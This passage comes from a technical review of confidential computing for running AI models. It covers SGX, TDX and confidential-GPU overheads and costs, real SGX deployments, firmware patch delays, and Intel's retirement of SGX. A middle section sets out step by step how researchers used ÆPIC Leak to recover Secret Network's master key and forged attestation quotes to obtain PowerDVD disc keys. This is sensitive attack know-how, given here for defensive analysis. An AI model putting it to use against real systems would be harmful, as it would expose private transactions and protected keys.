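| TDX, one processor | 5.51% to 10.68% |
| TDX, two processors | 12.11% to 23.81% |
| SGX, two processors | Up to 230% |
| Confidential H100 | 4.4% to 7.5% |

TDX was slower than SGX on one processor mainly because any virtual machine adds some overhead. TDX added 3.02% to 7.01% overhead compared with an ordinary virtual machine, about the same as SGX added compared with running directly on the server. Customers who already rent virtual machines already have the overhead of virtualization. All the single-processor setups produced a token in well under 200 milliseconds, which is roughly the time a person takes to read a word.

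The results extend beyond Llama 2. Five other models with 6 to 8 billion weights had overheads of 3.1% to 13.1%, and a complete system that searched a document database for relevant text ran 6% to 7% slower in TDX.

Models that needed two processors did much worse, partly because of the encrypted link between the processors. Neither SGX nor TDX reliably kept data near the processor using it, because SGX presented all the memory as one block and TDX ignored the requested placement. The 70-billion-weight model did not fit in one processor's memory and missed the 200-millisecond target in TDX.

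Even on a single processor, dividing memory into smaller zones, which is meant to speed up machine learning, raised the overhead from about 5% to 42%. TDX also used 2 MB memory pages when 1 GB pages were requested, which added 3.19% to 5.20% overhead. A vendor who followed the usual tuning advice for unprotected servers could therefore make a protected one slower.

### When a processor costs less than a GPU

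A GPU generates tokens much faster than a processor, but it costs more to rent and can sit partly idle when few people use the model. Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost of generating a million tokens at Google Cloud's spot prices, which are discounted rates for spare machines. They used the 7-billion-weight model with prompts and answers of 128 tokens each.

With one request at a time, the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as TDX on a processor. The gap narrowed as more requests were processed together, and the costs were equal at 128 requests (a batch size of 128). Longer prompts removed the processor's advantage at smaller batch sizes. With four requests at a time, doubling the prompt length turned an 86% advantage into a 10% disadvantage.

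These cost figures are for TDX, but SGX was slightly faster on one processor, so an enclave should break even at a similar point. It is competitive for a small model that fits in one processor's memory, with short prompts and few simultaneous users. A hospital department that drafts a few short reports at a time might meet these conditions. A national service with thousands of simultaneous users, or a hospital that sends each patient's full history with every request, would not.

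The processor results also depended on AMX, the built-in matrix unit. With 8-bit weights, turning AMX off added as much as 96% to the throughput overhead and 1,700% to the delay, partly because the software had no efficient alternative. An older server without AMX would therefore be a poor substitute for a GPU, even if it were cheap to rent.

### Eight Blackwell GPUs

Asad and Grunseid tested newer and much larger equipment, a Xeon 6 server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and so benefits if the overhead is low. They ran each model on the same machine once with TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode and once in an ordinary virtual machine, so their figures exclude the overhead of virtualisation itself.

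| Workload | Software | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on one GPU | SGLang as released | 34.4% to 38.9% less throughput |
| Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU, 1 to 32 simultaneous requests | Modified SGLang | Less than 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | Modified SGLang | 1.5% less throughput |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | Modified SGLang | 2.8% to 3.6% less throughput |
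| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | Modified SGLang | 14.4% less throughput |
| Training two models on eight GPUs | Megatron | 11% to 13% more time per step |

SGLang is a widely used program for running language models. MiniMax-M2.7 has 229 billion weights but uses about 6 billion of them for each token.

Most of the loss with the released software came from a short wait in every step. Normally, the processor copies each new token from the GPU while the GPU calculates the next one. In confidential mode, the copy has to finish before the program can continue, so the GPU is idle in the meantime. Its utilisation fell from 74% to 57% with 64 simultaneous requests. Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a separate thread, which cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection.

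Sending commands to the GPU causes another delay. Each command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12.25. One program, vLLM, sent about 185 commands for each step of a model with 9 billion weights. The expected delay is

185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds,

and the measured delay was 2.28. That lengthened a 4.51-millisecond step by half and cut throughput by a third. Software can avoid much of this by recording a long sequence of commands and submitting it as one. In a simple test program, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

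With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink also takes time. It reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 10% to 18%, and software cannot remove that reduction. When each layer of a model is split across GPUs, they exchange partial results at every layer. They exchange the most while processing the prompt, because they handle all its tokens together, and much less while generating the answer one token at a time. A long answer therefore spreads the time spent processing the prompt over more tokens. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss for MiniMax-M2.7 and kept 94% of the throughput.

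The headline figure of 1% to 3% thus applies to modified software and long answers. A radiology report of 256 tokens would be closer to the 14.4% case. Asad and Grunseid also recommend splitting a model by expert (a group of weights that handles certain tokens) instead of splitting every layer, because the loss then shrank as prompts got longer. But the two tests behind this advice used different models and numbers of GPUs, so the splitting method may not explain the whole difference.

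Protection added almost nothing to the GPU's calculation time, did not raise its power use, and took up only 700 MB of its 183 GB of usable memory. Chrapek and colleagues had predicted that Blackwell's extra encryption would add a noticeable overhead. The NVLink results support this prediction for models on several GPUs, but the single-GPU results do not.

### A much larger overhead on an H200

*EnclaveX*, from TU Dresden, the SCONE company Scontain and the cloud provider STACKIT, reports a less favourable result. Its tests ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on an NVIDIA H200 in a TDX virtual machine. Compared with an ordinary virtual machine and an unprotected GPU, throughput overhead was 62.8% with one request at a time and 35.0% with 64 at once. The wait for the first token grew by between 11.2% and 38.3%, with smaller increases for longer prompts.

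*EnclaveX* describes this as similar to what Chrapek and colleagues found on the H100. In both studies, the overhead fell as the GPU had more work to do, but the *EnclaveX* overheads are several times larger. The tests differed in GPU, host processor, serving software and number format, and nobody has tested which of these caused the gap. Software is a likely cause, because in the Blackwell experiments the same kind of GPU lost either 39% or almost nothing depending on how the program handled its copies. The vendor should therefore measure its own model with its own software before relying on any published percentage.

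### What changes when a model leaves its enclave

Moving from an SGX enclave to a confidential virtual machine lets the vendor use GPUs and makes installation much easier. These advantages may be reason enough to move if the model is too large for one processor. Moving does not protect against an attacker with an interposer, since TEE.fail and DDRop both work against TDX.

The main disadvantage is that the guest's operating system is now inside the boundary. An attacker who exploits a flaw in its kernel, or in a network service that runs with full privileges, can therefore read the X-rays, the weights and the keys. Attestation does not prevent this, because the guest still started with the software the hospital approved. The hospital's auditors also have to approve a new measurement whenever the vendor updates the kernel.

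Some administrators can get into a confidential virtual machine without exploiting a flaw. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, which starts and supervises programs across a group of machines. *EnclaveX* points out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside the virtual machine and act as its most privileged user. If that administrator works for the cloud company, the hospital is again trusting someone it meant to exclude.

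*EnclaveX* tries to restore some of the separation that SGX provided. A module in the guest's kernel measures the model's program, and a separate service releases the keys only if that measurement is correct. The kernel also blocks attempts to dump the program's memory. These extra checks added about 15 milliseconds to an attestation of 1.16 seconds and did not measurably slow the model. However, the prototype skipped some checks because Intel's software could not verify quotes from its pre-production server and the verifier did not recognise all the GPU's measurements.

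This arrangement can stop an administrator who uses the normal tools, but not an attacker who takes over the guest's kernel. SCONE ran in simulation mode, which does not encrypt the program's memory separately, so the kernel that enforces the rules can also read the data. The vendor cannot fix this by putting an SGX enclave inside the virtual machine, because TDX does not allow it. AMD's processors can divide a virtual machine into four privilege levels, and researchers have used these to protect a program from the guest's operating system. On TDX, the vendor's simplest precaution is to remove remote logins and unneeded services from the guest, so that an attacker has fewer ways to reach its kernel.

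## The record of deployed systems

SGX's record in real use can also inform the choice between an enclave and a confidential virtual machine. Companies say little about what they run in their enclaves, so much of what is known comes from vendors. The deployments that outsiders have examined most closely are a blockchain and a Blu-ray player, not machine-learning services.

### Who has used SGX

Intel says early customers mainly used SGX to protect highly sensitive data such as encryption keys, and needed a fair amount of skill to integrate it. Key management suits enclaves well because the code is short, the keys fit easily even in client SGX's memory, and cryptographers know how to write routines whose memory accesses do not depend on a key.

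Schulze, Holz and Freiling (2026), in *CCX*, name Microsoft, IBM, Mozilla and the messaging service Signal among the users of SGX. Signal uses enclaves for private contact discovery, which tells users which of their contacts have Signal accounts. The user's phone checks the enclave by remote attestation before sending it phone numbers, so that Signal's staff cannot read them. The program is small, but like a language model it needs oblivious lookups, because otherwise the host could tell which numbers it was looking up.

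Some blockchains use SGX to keep transactions private. On most blockchains anyone can read every transaction, but Secret Network's machines decrypt and process transactions inside enclaves. In *SoK*, the study published at SGX.fail, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues put the network's market value at $150 million in October 2022. They also examined PowerDVD, CyberLink's program for playing ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs, which used SGX to hide the discs' decryption keys from the PC's owner. They thought it was perhaps the largest SGX deployment by number of users who need a machine with SGX.

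### Clinical models and pooled hospital data

The published case closest to the hospital example is BeeKeeperAI's platform for validating clinical models. According to Intel's *The State of Confidential Computing*, the platform was used to validate three models: an index of how stable a patient's circulation is, a tool for detecting COVID-19, and a tool that helps choose treatment for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.

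To validate a model, someone has to run it on patient records that were not used to train it and compare its predictions with the known diagnoses. Normally either the developer gets the records or the hospital gets the model. With an enclave, the developer can measure the model's accuracy without seeing the records or giving the hospital the weights. The hospital would still have to check what leaves the enclave, since a dishonest developer could build the model to hide patient data in its output.

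Intel does not explain how BeeKeeperAI divides the work, whose records the models ran on or how accurate the models were, and it mentions no outside audit. It also names Leidos, an IT services company that uses SGX to streamline clinical drug trials, but does not say which part of a trial runs in an enclave. Because Intel sells the processors, its account is good evidence of little more than that these customers existed.

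The brain-tumour project that Quoc and colleagues describe is somewhat better documented. Its enclaves hid each hospital's model update from whoever ran the central server, and the hospitals verified the enclaves by remote attestation. This was a meaningful check because the hospitals had something to lose, but attestation cannot reveal whether the enclaves' memory accesses leaked patient information. The account also comes from secureTF's developers.

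### How long patches took to arrive

Van Schaik and colleagues started from the difficulty of patching SGX. Intel could not rely on the operating system to load new microcode, because the operating system might be compromised, so it sent the microcode to computer makers to include in their start-up firmware. Owners then had to install the firmware by hand.

To measure the delay, the researchers downloaded every firmware update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI, and found about 173,000 microcode updates in them. About 5,300 of these were the first to fix one of six well-known SGX flaws on a particular product. The median time from a flaw becoming public to the release of a fix for a product was 52 days for the six makers, with HP at 25 days and Lenovo at 125. For comparison, the researchers cite a study of software flaws in which 78.8% had a fix by the day of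 disclosure.

The true delays were probably longer, because the survey counted only products that eventually got a patch and could not detect whether owners installed it. But it covered product lines on general sale, and a cloud company with its own firmware team might patch faster. Intel has also made some later fixes installable without a reboot.

Intel's attestation service also kept rating unpatched machines as trusted for months after ÆPIC Leak became public on 9 August 2022. Intel originally planned to stop doing so by 7 March 2023. After van Schaik and colleagues reported their findings, it moved the date up to 29 November 2022 for some machines and January 2023 for others.

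### One server and a whole network's secrets

During that gap, the researchers used ÆPIC Leak against Secret Network, whose enclaves all held the same 32-byte master key:

1. They bought a server with a Xeon E-2334 processor, which had the flaw but still passed attestation.
2. They registered it with the network. A machine that proposed new blocks needed a deposit of about $35,100, but any other machine only had to pass attestation. The network then sent the master key to the server's enclave, which saved it in a sealed file.
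3. They made the enclave open the file, used page tracking to stop it just after it had prepared the sealing key, and read parts of that key with ÆPIC Leak.
4. They worked out the missing parts and decrypted the file.

The fourth step relied on a regularity in AES, which expands a 128-bit key into a series of round keys of four 32-bit words each. ÆPIC Leak could read only the last three words of each round key. If one round key is a₀, a₁, a₂, a₃ and the next is b₀, b₁, b₂, b₃, then AES sets b₁ = b₀ ⊕ a₁, so the missing word is

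b₀ = a₁ ⊕ b₁.

The researchers could run the key expansion backwards from one complete round key. They did not know which round the key belonged to, so they tried each round until one opened the file.

The master key could decrypt every private transaction since the network introduced its contracts in September 2020, though the researchers tried it only on their own. It did not let them steal funds, because the protection of funds does not depend on enclaves. Secret Network's developers stopped new machines from joining, then readmitted only machines whose processors lacked the ÆPIC flaw, and planned to move to a new master key. These measures could not protect old transactions if someone else had already taken the old key.

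Laboratory experiments had already shown that ÆPIC Leak could extract keys from an enclave. The attack on Secret Network showed that a machine could still pass a working system's checks months after its flaw was made public. The network's users had believed they were safe because its documentation wrongly said that it admitted only a class of server hardware on which nobody had demonstrated the flaw. The vendor of the X-ray classifier would run a similar risk if it released the weights to many servers, since an attacker would need to break into only the least secure one.

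### When a vendor accepts unpatched machines

Intel's service reported when machines running PowerDVD were out of date, but CyberLink accepted them anyway. Van Schaik and colleagues extracted the attestation key from an unpatched Skylake laptop processor using Foreshadow, an attack public since 2018. They then ran CyberLink's key-downloading enclave as an ordinary program and signed false quotes for it. CyberLink's server sent them the disc keys, and they played a disc on a Linux computer without SGX.

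CyberLink had a commercial reason to accept unpatched machines. Few people who buy a film player know how to update their computer's firmware, so refusing those machines would have locked out many customers. The researchers expected CyberLink to keep accepting them. They also found that CyberLink had shipped the product with what appeared to be a debugging file, which contained a nearly identical, unprotected copy of the code it had encrypted for the enclave. Processor patches could not correct that mistake.

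The vendor in the hospital example is better placed to refuse an unpatched server, because it deals with a few cloud machines rather than the public. But it would lose more from a leak. The researchers advised CyberLink to give small groups of customers different keys so that it could trace a leaked key and block it on future discs, but the vendor cannot block a leaked copy of its weights.

### Phala shuts down its SGX machines

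Phala (2025), a company that runs a blockchain-based computing network, announced on 30 September 2025 that it was shutting down all its SGX machines because of the WireTap attack. It stopped admitting new SGX machines immediately and said it would move to TDX and NVIDIA's protected GPUs. Its main reason was that forged quotes would defeat the network's method of establishing trust. Phala also said the move fitted its long-term plans and that it had made little use of SGX.

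According to Phala, the attack had not affected its network, because a closed group of machines held the master key and no machine had joined the group since the network began. This restriction would have helped, since a forged quote alone would not have got an attacker into the group.

Later that autumn, the TEE.fail attack undermined Phala's case for its new platform by working against both TDX and DDR5 memory. Phala had described TDX as "hardened against physical bus-level attacks" and outside WireTap's scope because it used DDR5. One TEE.fail demonstration used dstack, which Phala had just listed as unaffected because it did not depend on SGX.

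### Thefts that nobody would notice

None of these cases involves a criminal stealing a model or patient records from an enclave. Intel has called SGX the "most researched, updated and battle-tested" technology of its kind in data centres, and years of public attacks have led to many fixes. The absence of reported thefts is limited evidence of security, because most of the attacks would leave the victim few traces to find. A hostile kernel controls the machine's logs, and a forged attestation quote looks the same as a real one. After learning of the flaw, Secret Network's developers could not determine whether anyone had exploited it.

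A thief could also run a stolen classifier privately for years, and a company that discovered a theft might prefer not to announce it. The published cases also overrepresent systems that are easier for an attacker to reach. Van Schaik and colleagues studied two products, and in both the attacker could own the machine. A server in a guarded data centre is harder to reach, so their success does not show how often deployments fail.

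### From consumer processors to the last Xeon

Intel originally included SGX in consumer processors but later dropped it. Intel said its PC plans had shifted towards security features designed for particular uses, while it was "full steam ahead" with SGX on its Xeon servers. The removal left PowerDVD dependent on older PCs, many of which could no longer reach a fully trusted status.

SecurityWeek reported that when Intel introduced TDX in its fourth-generation Xeon server processors, it described TDX as an additional choice, not a replacement for SGX, and increased the standard enclave size on most models. In its platform security report, Intel (2026) still listed SGX for isolating applications and TDX for isolating virtual machines.

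On 9 October 2026 Intel announced that Diamond Rapids would be the last generation with SGX. Tom's Hardware notes that the announcement came only five years after SGX reached Intel's mainstream servers. Diamond Rapids is due in 2027 (Roach, 2026, *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*). The next generation, Coral Rapids, should follow in 2028 and bring back hyperthreading (Killian, 2026, *Intel Confirms HyperThreading Returns Starting With Coral Rapids In 2028*). Diamond Rapids therefore appears to lack hyperthreading, so the published form of AEX-NStep would not work on it.

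The reasons Antipov reports are convenience and demand, not attacks on SGX. Developers have to adapt programs to enclaves, which is reasonable for a small critical component but burdensome across thousands of virtual servers. TDX runs existing software, and Microsoft, Google, IBM and Alibaba already offer it in their clouds. Intel also wants to protect AI agents that work with companies' internal documents, and is working with NVIDIA to coordinate the protection of processors and GPUs. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interprets the decision as an implicit admission that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies.

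Intel has promised to support existing SGX servers with security updates into the early 2030s. If the vendor buys a Diamond Rapids server in 2027, it may get updates for only about five years. The enclaves would still run after that, but Intel might never fix flaws found later. The vendor should also ask how long Intel will keep publishing the signed data that verifiers need, since old processors lost remote attestation when Intel closed its EPID service.

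### What existing users have to redesign

Intel has published guidance on moving to TDX and to confidential containers, which package a program to run in a protected virtual machine. A classifier that runs in Gramine should be fairly easy to move, because its framework is an ordinary Linux program. Adapting the security design takes more work. Antipov points out that organisations that use SGX to verify a particular software component have to check whether a virtual machine still meets their requirements.

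| What the SGX system relies on | What has to change with TDX |
|---|---|
| Customers approve the measurement of one enclave | They have to approve the virtual machine's firmware, kernel and programs, and update the software that checks quotes |
| The receiving and storage code stays outside the enclave | The vendor has to move that code to another machine or trust it with the X-rays |
| Enclaves with different owners share one program | Each owner needs a separate virtual machine |
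| The processor derives the key to sealed files | The vendor has to open the files on the old processor and encrypt them again under a key that the new virtual machine can obtain |
| The local operating system is outside the boundary | The vendor has to secure and patch the guest's operating system |

Sealed files need attention first because the vendor must move their data before retiring the old server. The old enclave can attest the new virtual machine and send it the data directly, but only if someone adds that function while the enclave still runs.

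### Running SGX programs on Arm

Schulze and colleagues built CCX for developers who may want to keep the enclave model but change the processor. It runs SGX programs on processors with Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which by itself protects whole virtual machines. CCX reproduces the SGX instructions in the Monitor, the most privileged firmware on an Arm machine. The kernel or program issues an SGX instruction as before, and the Monitor carries it out and controls which memory each enclave can use.

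Developers can leave their source code unchanged but have to recompile it with modified versions of Intel's tools. Schulze and colleagues ran a database, a cryptographic library, a data-analysis tool and a federated-learning framework this way. They report that these ran at close to the speed of unprotected programs and, in most tests, faster than with SGX.

The evaluation of CCX used an emulator and a development board because no CCA hardware was publicly available, so the reported speeds are estimates for a real server. Like SGX, CCX leaves defending against side channels largely to the enclave's developer, and its threat model excludes attacks on the hardware. An Arm chip cannot produce a quote that traces back to Intel's root key, so customers would have to change their attestation checks even though the program stayed the same.

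Earlier projects brought SGX programs to AMD processors. One of them, vSGX, runs each enclave inside a confidential virtual machine. According to Schulze and colleagues, this enlarges the trusted computing base and slows programs that often cross the enclave's boundary. A hospital's classifier crosses that boundary only a few times per X-ray, so the slowdown might matter less there than the extra code to trust.
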